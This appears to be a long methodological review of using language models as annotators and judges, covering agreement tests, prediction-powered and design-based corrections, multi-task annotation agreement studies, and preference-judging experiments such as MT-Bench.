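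In simulations, Calderon and colleagues found that adding label categories makes the test harder for a model to pass when the annotators are reliable, but easier when they are unreliable. With unreliable annotators, the model and the excluded annotator both fail to match the others' labels, so they tie. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to report human agreement alongside the result and, when agreement is low, to use a tolerance of 0.1 or less and label more items. These steps help, but unreliable human labels are still a poor reference for judging the model.

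### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

Baumann and colleagues found that passing the alt-test also doesn't guarantee that a study using the labels reaches the right conclusion. They call it "LLM hacking" when a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a false finding, whether intentionally or not. The name comes from p-hacking, where researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

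Each of their hypotheses was about whether a label was more common in one of two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They tried at least five prompts with each model. When the human labels showed no significant difference between the groups, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Half the sum of these three rates gives the 31% risk already mentioned.

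A dishonest researcher who picked among the models and prompts could find a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses where there was none, hide 98% of the real effects and reverse 68% of them. With only the seven best models, she could still invent an effect about 70% of the time.

It is hard to predict which studies will go wrong. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on factuality and political ideology. It did not correlate significantly with how well human annotators agreed, and one task had a 50% risk despite a 93% accuracy score (weighted F1). No style of prompt was reliably safe, though changing the prompt could flip an individual result.

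These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because they treat 0.05 as a strict cutoff. If the human labels give p = 0.06 and the model's labels give p = 0.04, that counts as an error, though the two sets of labels may be nearly identical. The error rate approached 70% for results near the cutoff, but Baumann and colleagues also found many errors far from it, which suggests that the models' mistakes are often biased in one direction.

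### Correcting the total with a small human sample

A consistent lean is something a researcher can measure and subtract. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this and still get valid confidence intervals, whatever model supplies the predictions. For an average, the estimate is:

estimate = (mean model label on the items people didn't label) + (mean of human label minus model label on the items they did)

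Suppose one party's supporters wrote 10,000 posts, of which 20% are toxic. A model flags all the toxic posts plus some harmless ones, 30% in total. People label a random sample of 200 posts and find that 42 are toxic, or 21%. The model flags 63 of the same 200, or 31.5%, so it overestimates the toxic share by 10.5 points on this sample. If it flags 30% of the other 9,800 posts, the corrected estimate is 30% − 10.5% = 19.5%.

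It may seem that the human labels do all the work here, since they gave 21% on their own. The same formula can be rearranged to show what the model adds:

estimate = (human mean) + λ × (model mean on the other items − model mean on the human sample)

With λ = 1, this is the original estimator. The model flagged a slightly larger share of posts in the human sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many toxic posts, so the correction lowers the estimate from 21%. The human-only estimate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and the correction reduces it to 2.2.

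The original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone if the model is bad. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by choosing λ from the data. With λ = 0 the researcher ignores the model. The best value is

λ = Cov(human, model) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(model))

where n is the number of items with human labels and N the number without. In the example λ is about 0.65, the estimate is 20.0% and the standard error falls to 1.9 points. People working alone would have to label about 470 posts to match that.

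#### How much the model saves

With plenty of model labels and the best λ, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between human and model labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that this is also the fraction of human labels saved at the same precision. A researcher who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels needs 750 at a correlation of 0.5 and 190 at 0.9. Each human label gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels would without model labels, which is 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9.

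Choosing λ well matters most for mediocre models. According to a variance formula in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), if human and model labels are equally spread out, the original estimator with λ = 1 doesn't reduce variance when their correlation is 0.5, and increases it at lower correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, it reduces variance by 80%, almost as much as the tuned version.

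Accuracy is a poor guide to these savings. The toxicity model above is 90% accurate, but its correlation with the human labels is 0.76, so it can save at most 58% of them. If only 5% of posts were toxic, a model that labelled every post harmless would be 95% accurate and save nothing. Gao and colleagues note that a model whose scores correlate negatively with people's can still save labels, since squaring the correlation removes its sign. They tested the method on comparisons of machine-translation systems, where the relevant correlation is between the difference in two systems' human scores and the difference in their automatic scores. They see automatic scores as a way to save human labels, not to replace them.

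The correction depends on a representative human sample. Song and colleagues list two conditions that are easy to break: the researcher must choose the sample at random from the same population as the other items, and the model must not have trained on it. If the model has trained on the sample, its errors there will look too small and the confidence interval will be too narrow. For example, if a model has memorised PolitiFact's verdicts, researchers could learn little from its accuracy on those claims about its errors on claims that nobody has checked.

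### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists often want to run a regression on the labels or track them over decades. For this purpose, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning. It gives every document a corrected label, which in its simplest form is:

corrected label = model label + (R/π) × (human label − model label)

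R is 1 if a person labelled the document and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose that document for human labelling. If she chooses 2% of posts and a person marks a post as not toxic after the model marked it toxic, the corrected label is 1 + (1/0.02) × (0 − 1) = −49. This makes no sense as a label for that post, but it accounts for the roughly 50 similar mistakes that nobody checked. The researcher then uses the corrected labels in her regression.

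If every document has the same chance of selection, the average corrected label is the mean model label plus the mean human-minus-model gap. This is prediction-powered inference with λ = 1, with the model mean now covering all the documents, including those with human labels. Including π lets the researcher deliberately label more documents from a rare group or an early decade, as long as she knows every document's selection probability and none is zero. Across 18 classification tasks, Egami and colleagues report low bias and confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should.

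Even a good model's labels may need correction, as Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*. They labelled statements as expressing solidarity or anti-solidarity towards migrants and recorded the basis for each, such as compassion or shared group membership. The best models, including GPT-5, matched the human labels about as well as people matched each other. But the raw model labels overstated how often solidarity was based on group membership. After correction, compassion was the most common basis, as it was in the human labels.

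Neither method corrects individual labels. Corrected totals are enough for a historian who wants to know whether solidarity declined, but not for a website that must decide whether to put a warning on a particular claim, or for a developer who needs the right label on each pair of answers for a reward model.

#### Correction in practice

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method on their social-science tasks. When they mixed human labels with uncorrected model labels, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real effect came out significant. Correction lowered this rate sharply, and the related method reached the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, correction also increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

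They also found that human labels did well on their own. With 100 human labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%. That is weak evidence, because an analysis of 100 items rarely gives a significant result (purely random labels had a false-positive rate of 8% and missed 93% of real effects). The stronger evidence is that 1,000 human labels without any model led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, which was better on average than every method that used model labels.

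In theory, a correction with the ideal λ should never be less precise than the human labels alone. But the researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample, and the standard formulas for the confidence interval are only reliable in larger ones. A correction also gains very little if the correlation is low. Someone who can afford a thousand good human labels should therefore check whether adding a model narrows the interval.

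### The limit when the judge is no better than the system it judges

Developers often want a model rater to score a new AI system because finding human experts is slow and expensive. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that using a model rater saves at most half of the human labels if the rater is no more accurate than the new system.

In their setup, each answer is either right or wrong, and the developer wants to estimate b, the share that is right. She has reliable scores for a random sample of answers and the judge's scores for many more. They proved that no unbiased method can make a human label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, so tuned prediction-powered inference is the best possible method under these conditions. They also showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the rate at which the judge's scores match the reliable ones is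 between one half and b. In that case, even unlimited model labels can at most double the value of a human label.

Suppose, for example, that the new system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge scores 90 of the 100 correctly. At that agreement rate, the judge is most useful if it rejects all ten wrong answers and also rejects ten right ones. Even then, only half of its 20 rejections are justified. The squared correlation is 0.44, and a human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, its agreement rate is still 90%, but the squared correlation falls to 0.20 and the value of a human label to 1.25.

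Without correction, a weak judge can rank systems backwards. For example, a judge might score answers to two-option questions by comparing them with its own, while several new systems correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. Each additional correct answer then differs from the judge's, so the best system gets the lowest score.

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much a model judge could reduce the need for human labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong scores, the value of a human label stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the value a little, to slightly above two for a system five percentage points less accurate than the judge.

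A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the new system can exceed this limit, making each human label worth up to four. Judging may also be much easier than answering, for example if the judge has a source document that the system didn't see. Dorner and colleagues also assume that the developer picks answers for human scoring uniformly at random. More careful sampling could do somewhat better, but in their experiments it rarely more than doubled the value of a label at the frontier.

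### Sending doubtful items to people

One refinement is to have people label the items on which the model is least certain. In the simplest version, the researcher asks the model to state how confident it is in each label, sends the lowest-scoring items to people and keeps the model's labels for the rest. This puts human effort where mistakes are most likely, but it doesn't correct the model's confident mistakes. Suppose people relabel the 200 least certain of 1,000 claims, and the model confidently marked 40 false claims as true among the other 800. The estimated share of true claims will be four percentage points too high, even if people label all 200 correctly.

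The researcher also can't use those 200 claims to correct the other 800, because the 200 are unusually hard. Confidence-driven inference, the related method that Baumann and colleagues tested, solves this by giving every item some chance of human labelling. A small statistical model predicts where the language model is likely to be wrong, and those items get a higher chance. One-tenth of the sampling is done without these predictions, so confident labels get checked too. Dividing by the probability of selection, as in design-based supervised learning, then removes the bias.

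Baumann and colleagues found that routing, meaning how researchers chose the items for human labelling, mattered much less than how they used the labels afterwards. Dorner and colleagues warn that when comparing AI systems, letting a judge abstain when it is unsure can add a new bias, because it may abstain more often on some systems' answers than on others'.

### What these methods take to be a correct label

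In the alt-test, the right label is whatever the other annotators chose. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the majority label gets a perfect advantage probability. For truthfulness, this is a problem if most annotators believe the same falsehood, but the researcher can easily fix it by replacing the other annotators with a fact-checker's verdict. She then sets ε to zero and tests whether the model matches the verdict better than each person does. No such verdict exists for taste. An annotator who dislikes a popular film counts as a worse match, and the test favours a model that never expresses that opinion. The researcher can give dissenting raters more weight, but must then decide whose taste matters.

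The correction methods treat the human label as the truth and any difference between it and the model's label as error. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to mistakes in the human labels. For factual claims, a researcher can reduce those mistakes by paying for better fact-checkers or more time, and the fact-checkers are all trying to find the same answer. For preferences, two groups of people may have different averages without either being mistaken. Correction still works if the goal is to estimate the average preference of a particular population, but then the raters must be a representative sample of that population, and the items must be representative too.

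Baumann and colleagues needed an even firmer reference, so they dropped any item whose human annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error. This is reasonable for many factual questions, though some researchers prefer to calculate bounds that allow for ambiguous items. In a study of taste, dropping disputed items would discard much of what the researcher wants to know.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how many human labels a model can save. If two people's ratings of the same films have a correlation of 0.2, even a model that gave every film its average rating among all viewers would have a correlation of √0.2 ≈ 0.45 with one viewer's ratings, so it could save at most 20% of the human labels. The film ratings in He and colleagues' experiment have roughly this level of agreement, if their alpha of 0.199 is read as a correlation. For the crowd's labels of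 political claims, with an alpha of 0.098, a model could save at most about 10%. But for the claims, the researcher can use professional verdicts as the human sample. If these are more consistent than the crowd's labels, a good model can save a much larger share of them.

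## Agreement studies across many annotation tasks

Nakamura and colleagues think correction methods are often wrong to count every mismatch with a human label as a model error, because a second person might also have disagreed with that label. They had people and models label the same texts under the same codebooks for 14 political science tasks, and most of the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Other studies of many tasks found worse results for models, and on at least one task people agree almost perfectly while models give the wrong labels.

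Agreement between a model and a person may be low because the model lacks something that people have, such as an understanding of dialect, or because the text or codebook is so ambiguous that people would disagree about it too. Checking whether people agree with each other on the same items helps to tell these apart, since ambiguity can't be the main problem where they do.

### Fourteen political science tasks

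Nakamura and colleagues chose one concept from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. Three coders and 13 models then decided whether each text fitted the concept. The coders were the researchers, doctoral students in political science with no training in these tasks. They didn't discuss difficult texts or look anything up, so they worked from the same information as the models. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small model from May 2024, to GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

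The coders agreed far better on some tasks than on others, as these eight show:

| Concept | Texts | Alpha among coders | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages in a laboratory election | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | Survey answers about the cost of climate action | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.73 | 88% |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.46 | 85% |
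| Gun control | Gun-lobby editorials and letters to newspapers | 0.41 | 72% |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with retired US diplomats | 0.37 | 90% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | Advice to US leaders in Cold War crises | 0.27 | 64% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.02 | 53% |

The alpha for the diplomats' interviews is low largely because few passages were about commerce, which left the labels unbalanced. But on emotive rhetoric, the coders agreed hardly more often than if they had labelled at random.

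On the seven tasks with the highest human alpha, the coders averaged 0.61 with each other, and every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. On the other seven tasks, the coders averaged 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44.

The grouping partly explains the odd result that models agree with people better than people agree with each other. An alpha based on 100 texts is noisy, so sorting tasks by the coders' alpha puts those on which the coders happened to do badly into the lower group. It also makes the coders' agreement in the upper group look better than it is. Across all 14 tasks, the coders' average is 0.45, and the average for every model except Mistral 7B must lie between 0.38 and 0.54.

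This is good evidence that recent models are comparable to educated people who have just read the codebook. The word "equivalence" in the paper's title is a little too strong, since the researchers compared averages and didn't run an equivalence test with a margin. They also acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed better than they did.

GPT-5.5 helped to write the codebooks because most of the original studies hadn't published theirs, and this may have suited the models. Nakamura and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on three more studies with detailed codebooks from other researchers. In identifying economic and social policy in British manifestos, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who had 0.45 with each other. For nostalgia in manifestos, GPT-5.5 reached 0.54, against 0.56 among the original coders. The third codebook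 had 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan, with fine distinctions such as that between terrorism and assassination. GPT-5.5 and Opus had alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three doctoral students averaged 0.46. Strong models may therefore have an advantage over untrained people when there are many rules to remember.

### Texts that divide people also divide models

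Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time to find out where the disagreements fall. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third coder on 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. On the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

With only two labels, the third coder always breaks the tie when the other two disagree. The models therefore matched the majority label on about two-thirds of the texts that split the coders, whereas random guessing would match it on half. Calculating from the number of split texts gives a match rate on unanimous texts of roughly 93% in the more reliable tasks and 90% in the less reliable ones. So the models did almost equally well in both groups on texts of the same type. The main difference is that the coders split on 260 of 700 texts in the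 less reliable group, compared with 135 of 700 in the more reliable group.

The models also disagreed more with each other on texts that split the coders. The researchers measured disagreement with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 when the coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they split. But an 11-to-2 split among the models gives 0.26, so most of the models usually still gave the same answer to a text that divided the coders. Agreement among models therefore doesn't reliably show that a text is clear.

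These results could also arise if the split texts were merely difficult, with a correct answer that an expert would recognise. To check, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists for two of the tasks, climate security and fiscal policy. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts that models found easiest, but only 60% of the time on those that divided the models most, the same rate as the three students. The test was small, with ten texts of each kind per task, but it suggests that more expertise wouldn't have settled many of the disputes.

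The disputed texts have few linguistic features in common. Rare words, negation and hedging didn't predict disagreement, though coders disagreed somewhat more on longer texts. Disagreement seems to depend on how clearly the codebook's categories apply to a text. For example, a speaker at the United Nations warned that climate change threatened the survival of the Maldives, and it is unclear whether that counts as a claim about security. In a parliamentary speech, a minister praised a colleague's campaign for her local hospital, which might be emotive rhetoric or just politeness.

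#### Crowd workers

Ambiguous texts don't account for every bad label. Nakamura and colleagues also had 165 US crowd workers label 20 texts each, half of them texts on which the models agreed most and half on which they agreed least. The workers' average alpha with the three students was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts, and the models agreed with the students more than the workers did on 11 of the 14 tasks. The workers disagreed more on the texts where the models agreed least. But on the two tasks that specialists also labelled, the workers matched each other on only 60% of the texts where the models agreed most, compared with 93% for the specialists. Those texts weren't ambiguous, so the workers had probably misunderstood the task or weren't paying much attention.

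### Rewriting a codebook

If ambiguity in the codebook causes disagreement, a clearer codebook should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on the Cold War task, in which annotators decide whether a piece of advice is mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. Many texts are about both, such as a disputed memo that discusses both diplomatic steps to calm the border between Angola and Zaire and the military aid that might provoke new attacks there.

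The three students labelled the same 100 texts again with a revised codebook, and their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, perhaps because small models struggle with longer instructions.

The students' improvement is hard to interpret, since they had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new codebook. The crowd workers provide better evidence, because the researchers randomly gave 10 of them the old codebook and 12 the new one. Alpha was 0.05 among workers with the old codebook and 0.36 among those with the new one. But raw agreement with the students was only slightly higher with the new codebook, at 66% compared with 60%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A clearer codebook can apparently make annotators agree more with each other without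 bringing their labels much closer to what the researchers meant.

It is also unclear which change caused the improvement. The researchers describe clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases, yet the two versions printed in their appendix have almost identical definitions and rules. The visible addition is four example passages, two political and two military. If these caused the improvement, a few well-chosen examples may help more than another page of definitions. However, this is only one codebook, for a task with unusually large room for improvement.

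Smaller changes to the prompt affected agreement less. In a test of 64 prompt variants on seven open models, adding classification rules raised agreement with people by about three percentage points, and assigning the model a role, such as human classifier, raised it by about one point.

### Bounds for texts without a single right label

Some texts stay ambiguous under any sensible codebook. Forcing them all into "no" would make the labels more consistent, but it would also bias the total. Nakamura and colleagues instead calculate the lowest and highest totals that the ambiguous texts allow:

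lower bound = share of all texts that are clear and labelled yes

upper bound = lower bound + share of all texts that are ambiguous

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 speeches, of which 250 are clearly about climate security and 100 are ambiguous. The share about climate security is then between 25% and 35%.

The researcher can avoid reading every speech for ambiguity by judging a random sample and using disagreement among several models as a first guess for all of them. She then corrects the guesses with the formula from design-based supervised learning, with ambiguity in place of the label. The correction matters because models often agree on texts that people disagree about. Running one model repeatedly is less reliable than using several. Over ten runs, GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts the coders disagreed on and 11% of the others, but Gemma 3 27B hardly ever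 changed its label in either group.

The bounds reflect the uncertainty from ambiguous texts, but they can be very wide. If a researcher treated every text that split the three students as ambiguous, the upper and lower bounds would be 19 percentage points apart on the more reliable tasks and 37 on the less reliable ones. The range is even wider for comparisons. If one party's share is between 25% and 35% and another's is between 30% and 40%, the second party's share could be anywhere from 5 points lower to 15 points higher than the first's. In their basic form, the bounds also assume that every label on a clear text is correct, so they don't account for errors that the models share.

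### Tasks on which people agree and models don't

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a new collection of 20 datasets with human judgements on subjects ranging from grammar to medical safety. The models are now old, but the results show how strongly their agreement with humans depends on the task.

The table gives results for GPT-4o, the best model on average. The score is Cohen's kappa for categories and a rank correlation for graded scales. A rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the items. The last column shows how well one person's judgements match those of the whole group. It probably overstates human agreement a little, because the group seems to include the person being compared.

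| Judgement | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary is consistent with its source (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Quality of recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Plausibility of a reply in a phone call (Switchboard) | Correlation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| English-to-German translation, 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
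| Categories for dialogue replies (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On summaries and recipes, GPT-4o was about as good as a person or better. On the categories for dialogue replies, people agreed reasonably well but GPT-4o barely beat chance, so ambiguity alone can't explain its poor result. Bavaresco and colleagues note that human disagreement doesn't fully account for the differences between datasets.

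Results on safety are mixed. People didn't agree much with each other either, but ambiguity alone should lower a model's score to about zero, not below it. Some models refused to answer, and the researchers replaced refusals with random labels, which would also pull the score towards zero. To score below zero, GPT-4o must therefore have differed from people fairly systematically. Newer models seem to have improved, as four passed Omar and colleagues' test on the related DICES-350.

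The age of the models doesn't explain the whole gap between JUDGE-BENCH and the political science tasks. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, which was one of the models that scored at least 0.47 on the more reliable political tasks. Deciding whether a passage mentions taxes is probably easier than judging a conversation.

#### Property, expertise and source of the text

Models did well at judging whether an answer followed instructions. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 on ordinary items and 0.58 on items designed to mislead. All the models did poorly at judging how engaging a text was. Engagement is the closest of these properties to a pure preference, so this is another reason to doubt that preferences are always the easier case.

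On graded scales, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. Experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the experts may have had harder tasks. In the small test by Nakamura and colleagues, models agreed with specialists on about 90% of the easy texts, as often as the doctoral students did.

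Models also agreed with people more on text written by humans than on text written by machines. The researchers see this as a possible sign that models favour machine-written text. But the tasks differed here too. People usually rated the machine-written text for quality, while the questions about the human-written text covered things like grammar and toxicity.

#### Egyptian Arabic and small translation errors

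Models failed most clearly in a study at Apple, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), which compared four models with professional annotators who marked errors in translations and scored the results. For English into Egyptian Arabic, alpha among the annotators was above 0.90, but it became negative when a model replaced one of them. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions said to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of zero. The annotators did so, but the models, given the same instruction, scored these translations highly for their accuracy.

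The texts and the rule left little room for interpretation, so the errors clearly came from the models. They may have failed to identify the variety, or they may have identified it but given accuracy priority over the rule. Asking them to name the variety before scoring would have helped to separate these explanations.

Egyptian Arabic was an extreme case, but people generally did better than the models. Of the 44 combinations of language pair and subject area, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 and significantly worse in 20. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 3 and 32. Almost all the alphas, including those among people, were below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The models might have done better with more reasoning, since the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for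 two of them and set it to low for a third.

Minor errors fit both explanations. The researchers measured how well two raters' marked errors overlapped, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. On a set of German and English translations from 2023, two people scored 0.45 with each other for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The models scored 0.31 to 0.43 with people for major errors, but only 0.12 to 0.17 for minor ones. People often disagree about whether a slightly awkward phrase counts as an error, but the models also fell much further behind people on minor errors than on major ones. This gap matters more as translation systems improve, because the differences between them are then mostly minor errors.

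### Tasks on which people don't agree either

Models' results on evaluative language in TED talks look less like another failure when compared with people's. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) trained 24 linguistics students for a semester to label sentences as expressing emotion, judging someone's behaviour or assessing a thing. A senior linguist labelled 440 sentences as the reference.

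| Label | Students with each other | Students and the linguist | Each model with the linguist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Judgement of behaviour | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Assessment of a thing | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

All three models' labels matched the linguist's more closely than the students' labels did in every category, but Imamovic and colleagues consider both sets too unreliable for training a classifier. They attribute this partly to their own guidelines, which didn't specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies. When a speaker said "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student labelled this as an assessment of the years and another as a judgement of behaviour.

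The models also had their own weakness in recognising judgement. They recognised 84% to 90% of the sentences that the linguist had labelled as emotion, but only 16% to 22% of those labelled as judgement, many of which they labelled as emotion. A better codebook might reduce the confusion, but it seems to come partly from the models defaulting to the most obvious label.

Raters may struggle to identify sarcasm because they lack context. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, gave 100 short texts to 33 people, most of them academics, and eight versions of language models. People agreed well on sentiment and political leaning, as did most of the models, but both groups did badly on sarcasm. One supposedly obvious example was "You've really outdone yourself this time", which could just as well be sincere praise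 if the rater doesn't know what happened before. On emotional intensity, the models agreed with each other more than people did, but people gave significantly higher ratings, so the models' consistency may only mean that they share a bias.

It is harder to tell what causes models' errors in labelling Bangla hate speech. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, on 5,000 social media comments. Models such as GPT-4o mini often had F1 scores below 0.45. The six labels included "offensive", "harmful" and "violence", which the researchers intended to overlap. For example, they labelled a demand that someone be beaten with shoes as violence, though it is surely also offensive and harmful. Scores rose when they removed labels from the list, most of all when they removed "offensive". The study compared models only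 with the majority vote of three graduate students, which can't show how much of the error comes from the labels.

Some models also gave unstable labels. When Hasan and colleagues changed the annotator's identity in the prompt from a journalist to a non-journalist, 31% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels changed. This is a bad sign for its reliability as a rater, though some of the changes may have been on borderline comments. In the political science tasks, most models were more sensitive to prompt wording on texts that people disagreed about.

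Sometimes the human labels are the problem. For English-to-Hindi and English-to-Thai translation, Almaghout and colleagues found that alpha between two rounds of human annotation was near zero or negative, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one round much better than with the other. If the translations themselves were ambiguous, one would expect the model's agreement to be similarly low with both rounds. The researchers suspect that one round was faulty and suggest using models to flag such cases for checking.

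#### Why fact-checking needs a different test

Nakamura and colleagues barred their coders from using outside information. This made the comparison with models fair, and it did little harm when the question was whether a passage discussed public funds. But it means the study didn't test fact-checking. Suppose three coders without any statistics have to judge the claim that unemployment halved under a governor. They may disagree because none of them knows, and models without evidence may disagree for the same reason. Their disagreement would look just like ambiguity, but employment figures would settle most of it. A clearer codebook would help only with what remains, such as whether a fall of 45% counts as "halved".

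## Experiments on preference judgements

Researchers judge a model rater by whether it chooses the answers that people choose, because no outside facts can settle which of two AI answers is better. Since 2023, strong models have matched people's choices on some tasks about as well as a second person does. They do much worse when the two answers are similar in quality, and a model that predicts the majority's choice can still be wrong every time about what a minority prefers.

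### From MT-Bench to 2026

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 and a person chose the same answer 85% of the time when neither declared a tie, compared with 81% for two people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time and two people agreed 63% of the time, while random labels would agree 33% of the time.

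The 85% agreement figure makes GPT-4 look more reliable than it was. Zheng and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie, so the figure leaves out the pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself. Many of the other pairs were easy to judge because the models differed so much, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot. Agreement rose from about 70% for the most evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal. A developer checking whether a new version is slightly better than the last one should expect agreement closer to 70%.

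In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) found almost no agreement between GPT-4 and people, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.1. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 questions, some correct and others with factual errors, bad grammar or half the length. GPT-4 agreed more with Claude 1, with a kappa of 0.51. But crowd workers and experts had a kappa of only 0.08 with each other, so the human labels were probably too noisy for any rater to match well.

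Small models did badly too. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked four models of up to 8 billion parameters to compare the same pairs as their students. Three models' choices had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.25 with the human labels, and the smallest model's had none. When they instead inferred each model's preference from how predictable each answer was to it, the models mostly agreed closely with each other (a weighted kappa above 0.8) but much less with people. The pairs that the models disagreed on also differed from those that people disagreed on, whereas in Nakamura and colleagues' political science tasks, the texts that divided people tended to divide models.

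Later models haven't clearly improved on GPT-4's results, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which tests AI agents for caregiving, a model rater matched the majority of three people on 81% of 400 pairs. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75% of comparisons between research plans. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) covers 100 comparisons of answers written to reflect the values of groups in Singapore. Weighted kappa was 0.57 between the model and people and 0.55 between people, but the model's agreement with people fell to 0.32 when judging how well an answer captured the persona.

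Models do worst when neither answer is wrong and the choice is mostly a matter of taste. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models judging creative writing agreed with people's preferences 53.9% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports rank correlations between models and human panels that were typically 0.35 or lower. *LitBench* (2025) reports more favourable results for creative writing, with the best general-purpose models coming close to models trained specifically to judge it.

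For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) created versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in whether an advertisement came before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared two versions at a time and could declare a tie. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched between 44% and 50% of the human labels. Ai and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed, so it's hard to know how much better a model could have done.

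However, the models missed something that can be learned from the human comparisons. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was at first less accurate than all eight, but it beat them all after training on some of those comparisons. On new conversations, its accuracy rose from 40% to 51% when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label, and from 37% to 56% when it didn't. People liked labelled advertisements best at the end of the answer and unlabelled ones best late in the answer. Nearly all of the large models chose the end in both cases.

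### Answer order

Researchers test whether order affects a rater by showing it the same two answers twice and swapping their positions the second time. Zheng and colleagues made this test deliberately hard by using two similar answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 picked the same answer both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude v1 on 24%. When they were inconsistent, all three mostly favoured whichever answer came first.

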